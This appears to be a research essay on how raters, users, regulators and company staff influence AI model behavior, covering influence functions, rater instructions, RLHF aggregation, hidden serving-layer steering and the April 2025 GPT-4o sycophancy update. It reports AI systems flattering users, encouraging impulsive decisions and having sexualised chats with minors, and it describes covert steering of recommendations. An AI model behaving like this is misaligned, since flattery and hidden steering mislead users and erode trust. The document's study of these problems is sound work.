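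Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to human preferences. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and reversed 6.56 percent of the labels to favor longer answers. They then trained a reward model on the result and calculated how much each comparison added to its errors on 2,629 test comparisons where the better answer was short. The method would rate a reversed comparison as more harmful than an untouched one about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For labels reversed to favor flattery, the figure was 71 percent.

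The method also worked on the original data. People judged 47 of the 100 comparisons it rated most harmful to be mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

A company that knew who had made each comparison could add up the scores for a group of raters. It would need the weights, the training data and test comparisons that represent the behavior it cares about. The results depend on which test comparisons it chooses. When Min and colleagues took theirs from a different dataset, the 80 percent fell to 62 percent. Their results also concern the reward model, and much can change between its scores and the responses users see.

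A more serious weakness of influence functions is that a training example can score high even if leaving it out would change little. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to find examples that should make four open models more or less willing to decline unanswerable questions. They selected 2.5 percent of the training examples and retrained each model with those examples deleted or counted twice. The effects were unstable and sometimes went in the wrong direction. But when they kept the questions and rewrote the answers, the models' behavior shifted as intended, and by more than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples. A high score can therefore still identify a judgment that would have changed a model's behavior had it been different.

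Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence functions by training small models with and without the whole group of sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. The examples that influence functions ranked highest were relevant on average, but did not always contain the construction or fact. They also point out that removing single examples can miss the effect of a group. Repetition makes this worse. If a thousand raters prefer the same kind of answer, leaving out any one of them may change nothing, although together they determine the result. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant training data lowers the performance of attribution methods.

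### When either party would have been enough

The same thing can happen with two parties. Suppose users complain that an assistant flatters them, a regulator independently makes the same criticism, and either complaint alone would have persuaded the company to act.

| Who complains | Reduction in flattering answers |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 points |
| Users only | 10 points |
| Regulator only | 10 points |
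| Both | 10 points |

The users and the regulator both complained, and flattering answers fell by 10 points. The drop would have been the same if only one of them had complained. Each one's influence, as defined above, is therefore zero, even though nothing would have changed if neither had complained.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, divides the total among the parties. It considers every order in which they could have joined and averages what each one adds. If the users come first, they add 10 points and the regulator adds nothing. If the regulator comes first, the users add nothing. The users' share is therefore:

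½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 points

The regulator also gets 5. Zero is the right answer for a user group wondering whether its silence would have changed the outcome. The 5 comes from dividing up the credit, and does not predict the effect of removing anyone.

The Shapley value can also hide how the parties' pressures combined. If the company would have acted only when both complained, each would again get 5 points, although removing either one would now have prevented the entire change. A researcher should therefore report what would have happened without each party and without both, along with any division of credit. Ten parties have 1,024 possible combinations, and the researcher can observe only one.

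### What staff and documents reveal

Interviews can show which options a company considered, who objected and why it acted when it did. But researchers need access to people who took part in the decision and are free to discuss it. Each person may have seen only part of the process, and may exaggerate or forget their own role. They can only make an informed guess about what would have happened otherwise.

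Nobody appears to have published a survey that asks staff at AI laboratories who decides how models behave. For *Policy Maps* (2024), researchers asked people who work on AI safety how they usually write model policies, but did not ask whose view prevails in a disagreement. *PolicyPad* (2025) is based partly on 19 workshops where nine mental-health experts helped design new policies for OpenAI's models. At the end, researchers interviewed the experts about their contributions. This is good evidence that OpenAI consulted them, but does not measure their effect on the models. A survey of staff would be more useful if researchers asked several people separately about the same decision, including what each had proposed.

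Internal documents can record a decision before anyone has a reason to defend it. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes documents made public in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. According to them, Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to chatbot companions after safety staff warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions. DZRH's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex talking chatbots for minors* quotes a February 2024 meeting summary that recorded his view that Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed".

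That phrase is valuable evidence because a rejected proposal suggests what the company might have done without him. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes an employee who wrote that "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision" when staff wanted parental controls. This evidence is less direct because it is one employee's account of what managers said about Zuckerberg. Meta accused the state of "cherry picking" documents, and its spokesman said they showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users.

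Even a clear decision may not determine what the product does. NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports expert testimony in the same case that, in Meta's own tests, its chatbots broke the company's content policies up to 67 percent of the time.

Courts can also use only records that exist and that the parties hand over. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that news organizations accuse OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and concealing tools for searching its data. Filings with financial regulators are less selective than a plaintiff's exhibits, but they usually describe risks to investors and seldom explain a change in a model's answers. Leaked documents may explain such a change, but the leaker chooses what to release, and outsiders may be unable to authenticate it.

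### Changes nobody requested

All these methods can mislead a researcher who assumes that somebody wanted the change. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen model to write shorter, less heavily formatted answers in Korean. The share of answers with bullet points fell from 97.3 to 0.6 percent, but two behaviors that the training had not targeted also changed.

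One was the model's willingness to answer questions that it should have left open. These came from a Korean test of social bias, in which some stories do not contain enough information to choose between the people described. The original model chose someone in 18.6 percent of these cases. Han trained three versions on the new style and three more on the teacher model's original, longer answers to the same prompts. Training runs with different random seeds gave these changes from the original model:

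| Training answers | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New style | +1.34 points | +0.46 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Original long answers | −1.39 points | −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.53 |

The second group is an estimate of what the same training would have done without the style change. The two groups' averages differ by 2.34 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.18 to 3.60. Comparing the new style only with the original model would have given a much weaker result, because two of the three new-style runs were not clearly different from zero. OpenAI's investigation of the goblins had no comparison group of this kind.

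Han could not determine which feature of the style was responsible. Models trained on shortened copies of the long answers fell between the two groups. When Han used short answers that kept their expressions of doubt, the three runs gave −0.64, +1.71 and −2.52 points, so a single run could have supported either conclusion.

The other change was in financial advice. The original model included a required warning, such as the risk of losing the money invested, in 27.6 percent of the cases where one applied, but after the style training it did so in only 6.1 percent. Han then told both models how long their answers should be. At 200 characters or fewer, they did not clearly differ, and at 400 or more the gap was only 3 to 5 percentage points. Most of the drop therefore came from the answers being shorter. Han later found that the records for this part of the study could not confirm which model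 had produced each set of answers, so these results are less secure than those for social bias.

Whoever asked for shorter answers caused the drop in investment warnings, and may well have disliked it. A researcher looking for someone who wanted fewer warnings would have found nobody.

### Hidden changes in the serving layer

A company can also change a system's answers in the serving layer, the software that runs the model. The model scores each possible next word, and the software can adjust these scores before converting them into probabilities and picking a word. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) shows why an outsider who sees only the answers cannot tell such an adjustment from a change in the model.

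Suppose a model is equally likely to recommend either of two brands, and the company wants the first to appear 70 percent of the time. The software can do this by adding ln(0.7/0.5), or about 0.34, to the first brand's score and ln(0.3/0.5), or about −0.51, to the second's. The company could instead train the model to produce the same probabilities, and users would see no difference. Camargo proves that a suitable adjustment exists for any set of probabilities that includes only words the model could already have chosen.

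*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) tests a method for detecting hidden steering from a system's answers. The researchers rewrote Grok 4's system prompt, which xAI publishes, to favor a conservative Christian worldview. Their results suggest that the method also works on long, realistic prompts. But a bias test that detected a shift in a commercial product's answers would not show whether the shift came from the prompt, the weights or the serving software.

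Camargo describes three hypothetical scenarios: a government that requires approved framings of public issues, a company that secretly sells favorable recommendations, and a system that adjusts its persuasion to each user. Camargo presents no evidence that any major provider does these things.

Outsiders could learn more if companies published their weights or let auditors inspect their systems. Camargo also proposes that secure hardware sign a record of the model, software and settings in use. Auditors could then check whether any of these had changed between two dates, but would still need other evidence to find out who asked for the change.

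Changes in the serving layer can also affect behavior by accident. A company that compresses its model's weights to save money, for example, could change the model's answers without anyone having asked for different ones. Han compressed a model's weights and repeated the test of social bias. With one compression format, the model chose someone in the ambiguous stories 3.11 points more often, a larger effect than any of the three style-training runs had produced. Another format made no clear difference. Han tested each format only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

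## Contractors who rate model answers

Contractors can influence a model more directly than users, customers or regulators can, because their judgments can go straight into its training data. But they follow instructions that somebody else wrote. If a model becomes less flattering after a round of ratings, that may be because the contractors dislike flattery or because the company told them to mark it down.

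### From one judgment to the trained model

Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI, as Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*. They pick a task from a dashboard and read a user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of what that user has asked about before. They summarize what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of answers. One of OpenAI's guides describes an excellent answer as helpful, accurate and written in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human.

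Microsoft gives some of its contractors a simpler task, according to Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026), which summarizes reporting by 404 Media. The contractors see a picture a user uploaded, the user's request and two edits by Copilot, and choose the better edit. They consider whether each edit follows the request, leaves the rest of the picture alone and has visible flaws. They also consider its overall quality.

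If several raters judge the same answers, the company may combine their rankings, for example by majority vote, before it trains the reward model (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*).

Reward models usually predict the chance that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with the Bradley-Terry formula, 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting d is ln(70/30), or about 0.85, which gives a prediction of 70 percent. If one rater switches from B to A, d rises to about 0.90 and the prediction to 71 percent. Among 1,000 raters, one switch would move the prediction by a tenth of a percentage point.

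A company may show each pair of answers to only one or two people. Even then, a single rater's choices are diluted, because the reward model has to fit thousands of similar comparisons with the same weights. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who had worked on several companies' models said they sometimes deliberately picked the worst answer. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating answers.

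The 30 raters who preferred B can lose much more than the reward model's scores suggest. In the standard method, which Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) set out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, the company trains the main model to earn high scores but penalizes it for moving away from its earlier behavior. If λ is the strength of that penalty, and the model originally gave both answers equally often, the best possible result of training is:

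odds of A over B = e^(d/λ) = (70/30)^(1/λ)

With λ at 1, the model gives answer A 70 percent of the time, matching its share of the votes. With λ at 0.2, it gives A 98.6 percent of the time, so the minority almost never gets the answer it preferred. The company's engineers choose λ, and the raters never see it. If the company takes a majority vote before training, the minority's choices never reach the reward model.

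A small group of raters can still change the model's answers when the other raters are divided. Suppose 10 of the 100 raters always prefer A and the other 90 split evenly, so that 55 of the 100 prefer A. With λ at 0.2, the model will give answer A about 73 percent of the time. Without the 10, it would give each answer half the time.

### Who writes the instructions

Leaked documents from Meta, Google and xAI show that companies decide in some detail what raters should reward. Meta's standards ran to more than 200 pages and defined what its staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its chatbots, according to a Reuters investigation that Global News published in August 2025. Bellan (2025) reported in *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats* that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved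 the rules. The rules let chatbots have romantic conversations with children, and contractors were supposed to treat this as acceptable in their work even if they found it unacceptable themselves.

xAI calls its raters "tutors". Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, based on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees, reports that a training document told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". CBS News adds that Grok was supposed to neither confirm nor deny a user's bias, and to avoid claiming that both sides of a debate had merit when they did not. Tutors had to decide which debates those were, so even with such pointed instructions they had some room to apply their own politics.

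In late 2024, contractors who rated Google's Gemini chatbot were no longer allowed to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. GlobalLogic, the outsourcing company they worked for, had previously told them to skip such prompts, including ones about coding or mathematics, according to Android Authority. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports that the new directive came from Google and that the contractors were unhappy about it. Google said it wanted them to rate the parts they understood, which could include the formatting of a medical answer.

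Google said that contractors' ratings of Gemini's answers "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it measure how well its systems are working, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (2024). If so, the ratings could affect Gemini only through decisions Google's staff made after seeing them, such as which version to release, and a researcher who looked only at the training data would miss the raters' influence.

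Companies also write instructions to fix particular faults. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes 85 documents that Scale AI, a company that organizes rating work, had left open to anyone with the link. At least seven were confidential manuals for Google projects. These identified problems with Bard, Gemini's predecessor, such as difficulty with complex questions, and explained how contractors should address them.

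Companies that hire raters for AI developers can add their own rules. Futurism reported that Surge AI, which hires contractors to train models such as Anthropic's Claude, had safety guidelines covering medical advice, hate speech and violence. Surge last updated the leaked version in July 2024. How much of it came from Surge's clients is unclear, so an outsider could not tell whether a rating that followed the guidelines reflected the wishes of Anthropic, another client or Surge.

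### Whose judgment a rating represents

Coyne distinguishes three roles that a rater can have. In the role of extension, a rater deciding whether an answer is harmful should judge it as the model's designers would if they had time to judge every case themselves. The designers can overrule her whenever they disagree, because her job is to reproduce their views.

If a rater's role is to provide evidence, her judgment gives the model's designers a reason to believe something. A doctor's rating may be evidence that medical advice is dangerous, and ratings from a representative group may be evidence of what the public finds offensive. The designers would be irrational to ignore good evidence, but they still decide what to do about it.

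If a contractor's role is to exercise authority, the designers have a reason to change the model because of who the raters are, whether or not the raters have judged correctly. Coyne compares a group of raters with this authority to a "mini-legislature". A single contractor has no such authority, but a group could acquire it if it were randomly chosen or representative of the population and the company agreed to be bound by its decisions.

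Only authority makes raters' own preferences binding. Evidence lets those preferences count as information about the public, much like answers to an opinion poll, and extension gives them no weight at all. A company's choice of role should also affect how it chooses raters, checks their work and combines their judgments:

| Role | Suitable raters | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | As error, which the designers can correct |
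| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Usually as error, which a majority vote can reduce |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative group, or people who know its views well | As information, which the company should keep |
| Authority | A random, representative group | As a real conflict, which needs a fair rule such as majority vote |

Coyne classifies OpenAI's work on InstructGPT as extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they usually rejected applicants for the rating work who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. Anthropic's researchers treated ratings more like evidence that year. They let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select raters for agreement, although they discussed hard cases with the raters in a shared chat channel. Coyne's clearest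 examples of authority come from research projects, including one that lets a developer choose which groups, and in what proportions, decide how a comment filter works.

As Cox describes OpenAI's recent practice, contractors seem mostly to apply the company's preferences. OpenAI defines what counts as a good answer, and some contractors review the work of others. If ChatGPT becomes less flattering as a result, the contractors have helped carry out OpenAI's decision, whether or not they agree with it.

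One objection to giving raters authority is that they answer to the company that pays them. Coyne replies that a company could create an independent body and leave it alone, as governments do with independent agencies. Contractors are far from that independent. WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* reports that more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning during a dispute over pay and conditions. The article does not attribute this to their ratings, but people in their position could hardly insist on a rating that the company disliked.

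Coyne also warns that a company can appear to pass responsibility to raters while keeping control. For example, if a company selects raters for agreeing with its staff, it should not defend a model's answers by saying that people preferred them.

Raters may apply different standards when their instructions are unclear. OpenAI told its 2022 raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't specify whether to apply the company's standards, the public's or their own. Some raters probably used each, so the reward model learned from a mixture. In the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, US data workers also complain of unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training.

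### How much latitude raters have

Even clear instructions cannot settle every case. Suppose a user writes that she is tired and has trouble concentrating. One answer lists serious diseases that could be the cause, a second tells her to see a doctor and a third reassures her. Raters may choose differently depending on whether they care most about accuracy, caution or comfort, all of which are reasonable aims.

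Buyl and colleagues measured this latitude in two public datasets of human judgments: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. They took 21 principles from another project, including "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech". For each pair of answers, they asked GPT-4o which answer, if either, each principle favored.

The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of the pairs, where at least one favored one answer and at least one favored the other. In the rest, the principles favored only one of the answers or favored neither. Raters were also free to choose when the principles favored neither, so the 15 to 20 percent understates how often they could choose.

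When the principles agreed on an answer, the raters chose the other one 28.9 percent of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4 percent in the Peking data. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrariness, which is probably too harsh. The principles came from a different project, so nobody had asked the raters to apply them, and GPT-4o may have misjudged what some of them implied. When the researchers tested GPT-4o as a rater, it disagreed with the principles less than 1 percent of the time, because its choices were compared with its own judgments.

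To measure what raters cared about most, Buyl and colleagues counted how often they sided with each principle when it conflicted with another. They used these counts to give each principle a priority score, with the same formula as Bradley-Terry. If one principle scores one point higher than another, raters should side with it in about 73 percent of the conflicts between the two. In Anthropic's data, raters gave high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech came near the bottom, as one might expect in data collected to make a model less harmful. Raters sided with every principle in some conflicts and against it in others.

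The researchers then compared these priorities with those of several models. In the table, 0 percent means the model ranked the principles in the same order as the human raters, and 100 percent means the reverse order. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 50 percent on average.

| Model | Difference from raters, Anthropic data | Difference from raters, Peking data |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 14.3% | 15.9% |
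| Reward model based on Mistral-7B | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B, before and after training on rewards | 69.0%, then 71.2% | 51.3%, then 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B, before and after training on rewards | 39.1%, then 43.9% | 42.3%, then 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |

The reward models learned the raters' priorities fairly well, but training the main models on those rewards did not clearly bring them closer to those priorities, because the small increases are within the margin of error. This suggests that raters' priorities may not carry over from the reward model to the model people use.

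The test may have been too hard for the smaller models, though. Buyl and colleagues asked each model which of two answers was better, and did not look at the answers it would write itself. On Anthropic's data, even when all the principles favored the same answer, Llama-3 8B chose the other one about two-thirds of the time, so it may have been a poor judge.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 are models from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them. Their figures measure how closely the models agree with these raters, which is weak evidence that the raters influenced them. OpenAI and DeepSeek had no particular reason to make their models match these raters.

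Raters may disagree because they make mistakes, read an ambiguous rule differently or have different values, and the figures don't show which. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), Oesterling, Ren and colleagues use a rater's past decisions to try to distinguish these causes. One AI model marks the safety-related concepts in each text, such as a request for medical advice. A simpler model then learns how those concepts predict that rater's decisions. These simpler models predicted decisions with more than 80 percent accuracy and revealed consistent differences in safety priorities between demographic groups. A company could use such a model to decide whether to retrain a rater, rewrite a rule or choose whose values should prevail.

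### Changing the raters or the method

Differences between groups of raters affect a model's behavior only if they survive training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested whether they do by training the same models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers that a model without safety training had given to gender-related prompts. They scored each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings.

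When several people scored the same answer for the same quality, they disagreed in 85.3 percent of cases. Men rated answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated answers as 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. White participants' ratings produced a score 4.7 points higher than Black participants' did. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.4 points less toxic than those trained on men's.

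Training on ratings from the groups who saw more emotional awareness in the answers produced models with less of it. One likely explanation is that ratings from people who are already satisfied with an answer change the model less. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers and agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time. A judge with the conservative participants' standards might have ranked the models differently.

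These experiments measure influence more directly than a survey could, because they compare how the same model behaves after training on one group's judgments and after training on another's. They do not show what would happen if a company used no ratings at all.

The researchers also varied how they collected and combined ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than using the majority's rating, and a five-point scale reduced it 22 percent more than a choice between two options. These percentages are relative, so they can't be compared directly with the 3.4 to 5.0 points for groups. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 and using the majority's rating lowered it by 0.158, a difference of 0.084, or 8.4 points. The table gives all the results as differences, based on detailed results that vary slightly from the rounded figures above.

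| Comparison | Quality measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal or conservative raters | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| White or Black raters | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Female or male raters | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| Every rating or majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| Five-point or two-point scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| DPO or GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 |

For toxicity, keeping every rating mattered about 2.4 times as much as having women rate the answers instead of men. The choice of scale mattered only slightly more than the raters' gender. These comparisons are approximate because a point of toxicity may not be equivalent to a point of emotional awareness.

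The largest difference came from the training algorithm, which companies choose without input from raters. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model write several answers and rewards those that score above the group's average. When Ali and colleagues trained models to reduce toxicity and increase emotional awareness at the same time, DPO reduced toxicity about eight times as much as GRPO did.

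Averaging the ratings for each answer reduced toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping every rating, even though it left the model far fewer examples to learn from. This suggests that majority voting did worse because it discarded information about disagreement, rather than because it gave the model fewer examples. Keeping only the answers on which everyone agreed reduced toxicity by just 0.039, but about 15 percent of the answers remained, so a shortage of data could explain the poor result.

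The experiments used small models, prompts about gender, and ratings from two countries. Companies train much larger systems on many kinds of data at once, and changing their raters could have smaller effects, or larger ones if those raters all have similar preferences.

### How far AI judges have replaced raters

Companies have good reasons to use fewer human raters. An AI judge costs much less, and Coyne notes that in early studies, models trained on AI judgments did about as well on benchmarks as models trained on human judgments, or better. A company can give the AI judge a list of principles, or pay an expert to write grading criteria for a task and have the judge apply them to any number of answers. In February 2025, Google wrote that its AI raters "streamline evaluation and labeling processes".

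No company appears to publish the share of judgments that come from people, AI judges or expert-written criteria, so outsiders can't tell how far AI judges and written criteria have replaced human raters. Companies still used human reviewers in September 2026. An internal document that Cox obtained indicated that OpenAI's projects could include more than 10,000 contractors. Microsoft had at least hundreds of people reviewing Copilot, and Anthropic confirmed that it used human review to improve its models. But outsiders can infer little about contractors' share of the work from how many there are, because an AI judge can compare millions of answers while a person reads a few hundred.

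Some of the remaining work may be moving to specialists. Mercor, which supplies contractors for work on ChatGPT, told Cox that it hires experts for their "expertise and judgement". But this is one supplier's account of its own business, and in 2024 Google changed its rules to ask people to rate answers in fields they did not know.

AI judges also change whose preferences count. When a system uses written principles, the company's staff choose them and the judge interprets them using patterns in the text it learned from. The staff and whoever trained the judge therefore each gain some of the discretion that human raters had. Buyl and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the 21 principles fairly similarly on Anthropic's data, with democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views mostly near the top. If newer models are as similar, a company that replaces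 thousands of people with AI judges will lose much of the disagreement that Ali and colleagues found useful, even if the judges come from different makers.

Some contractors already have AI do their work without telling their employers. OpenAI's projects forbid this, but one contractor told Cox that people do it "all the time" and lose their jobs for it. Reviewers look for repeated words, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They aren't allowed to use AI detectors, which their instructions describe as unreliable, so they probably miss some cases. Contractors who rely on the same chatbot would tend to make the same choices, like the 10 raters who always preferred answer A, and could decide the result when the other raters were evenly divided.

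## Users' clicks, complaints and departures

Companies pay contractors to judge a model's answers, but they also learn from the people who use the product. A company can try a new version on some users and release it if those users seem to prefer it, or train the model on users' ratings, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users can also complain in public or stop using the product. In April 2025, users' clicks and complaints led to opposite changes in GPT-4o within a few days.

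### What a company learns from clicks

When OpenAI tries a new version on a small number of users (an A/B test), it looks at thumbs up and down, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that by April 2025 the company also paid close attention to how often people came back. A spokeswoman told the newspaper that a return visit "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

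Most, but not all, visits to ChatGPT can fairly be taken as a sign that it is good for the user. In research that included a month-long study of 981 people, OpenAI and MIT found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. In either case, their daily visits would not show that ChatGPT was good for them.

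Users' choices also go into training. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), from which ziyunli published extracts, reports that GPT-4o learned from head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but people liked the model, so engineers kept using the method. Some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

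A user signal can change what training favors even if every other signal stays the same. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.6 on the company's main reward signal and a flattering answer scores 0.4. Users' thumbs give the candid answer 0.3 and the flattering one 0.6. If the company adds the thumbs with weight w, the totals are:

candid: 0.6 + 0.3w

flattering: 0.4 + 0.6w

The flattering answer wins once w exceeds two-thirds. The main signal still favors candor, but no longer decides the result.

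### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o that spring and A/B tested the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

HH's training included a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept flattery in check. The company called this an early assessment and did not report a training run without the new signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say more bluntly that OpenAI had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked. The ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

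Some staff who tried HH before its release thought it felt wrong, but accounts differ on how clearly they said so. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more worried about tone and style. However, three employees told the New York Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, but OpenAI's review did not include one.

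OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on its testers' judgment. It released the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision. This is unusually direct evidence that users' clicks influenced the release, because OpenAI names both the alternative it considered and its reason for rejecting it. The admission is also embarrassing, which makes it more believable, although it spreads some of the blame to users.

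The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. ChatGPT began to flatter them, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. When someone jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Complaints began at once, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. OpenAI's tests had looked good, so the complaints and other early signs from the full release very probably caused the reversal.

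The complaints led OpenAI to withdraw only its newest update. It returned to a version from late March, known as GG, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in math, science and coding. OpenAI did not release GPT-5, which validated users less, until August.

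OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. It said it would block a launch over its testers' concerns even when A/B results looked good.

### Clicking on an answer and endorsing it

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This suggests that people enjoy a flattering answer when they read it but would object to a flattering assistant after a few weeks. However, the test users who liked HH may not have been the people who complained, since an average can rise even if a minority hates the change. OpenAI could have told these explanations apart by asking the test users again a few weeks later. Longer tests would help if people change their minds, but not if they disagree with each other.

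The evidence is better on how people's ratings relate to their stated wishes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how much they cared about seven qualities, including factuality, safety and creativity. They then scored 29,347 answers from 21 models, usually comparing about four answers to the same prompt. The table shows how much higher or lower, on a 100-point scale, an answer scored when it had a typical amount (one standard deviation) more of each feature than the answers it was compared with.

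| Feature of the answer | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Phrases expressing caution | +0.1 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.1 |

Length was the feature with the strongest association, but nobody had asked the participants about it. Their stated priorities barely predicted which features they rewarded. For example, people who ranked safety higher did not reliably give more credit for cautious phrases.

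Counting cautious phrases is a crude way to measure safety, and the count hardly matched the participants' own impressions of which answers were safe, so it is weak evidence that people don't know what they want. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people did favor models that were strong on the qualities they had named. They seem to have judged those qualities partly from visible cues. For example, they saw longer answers as more factual. A model trained on such ratings could learn to write longer answers without becoming more accurate.

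Written comments were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when they scored later ones. A company can therefore learn something from a specific complaint that it would miss in its average ratings.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, checked the facts in 50 conversations from the same dataset. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Truthfulness was what participants most often said they wanted, but in two cases, admittedly a small number, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes.

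### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. TechCrunch's *ChatGPT’s model picker is back, and it’s complicated* reported that paying users could choose GPT-4o again within about a week. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised a warmer GPT-5 that would be "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI also said it had fixed faulty routing and raised usage limits. It let users choose between faster and slower modes.

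The restored product differed slightly from the old one because OpenAI routed sensitive messages to other models, even in chats with GPT-4o. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, explained this in a September post that Willison (2025) reproduced.

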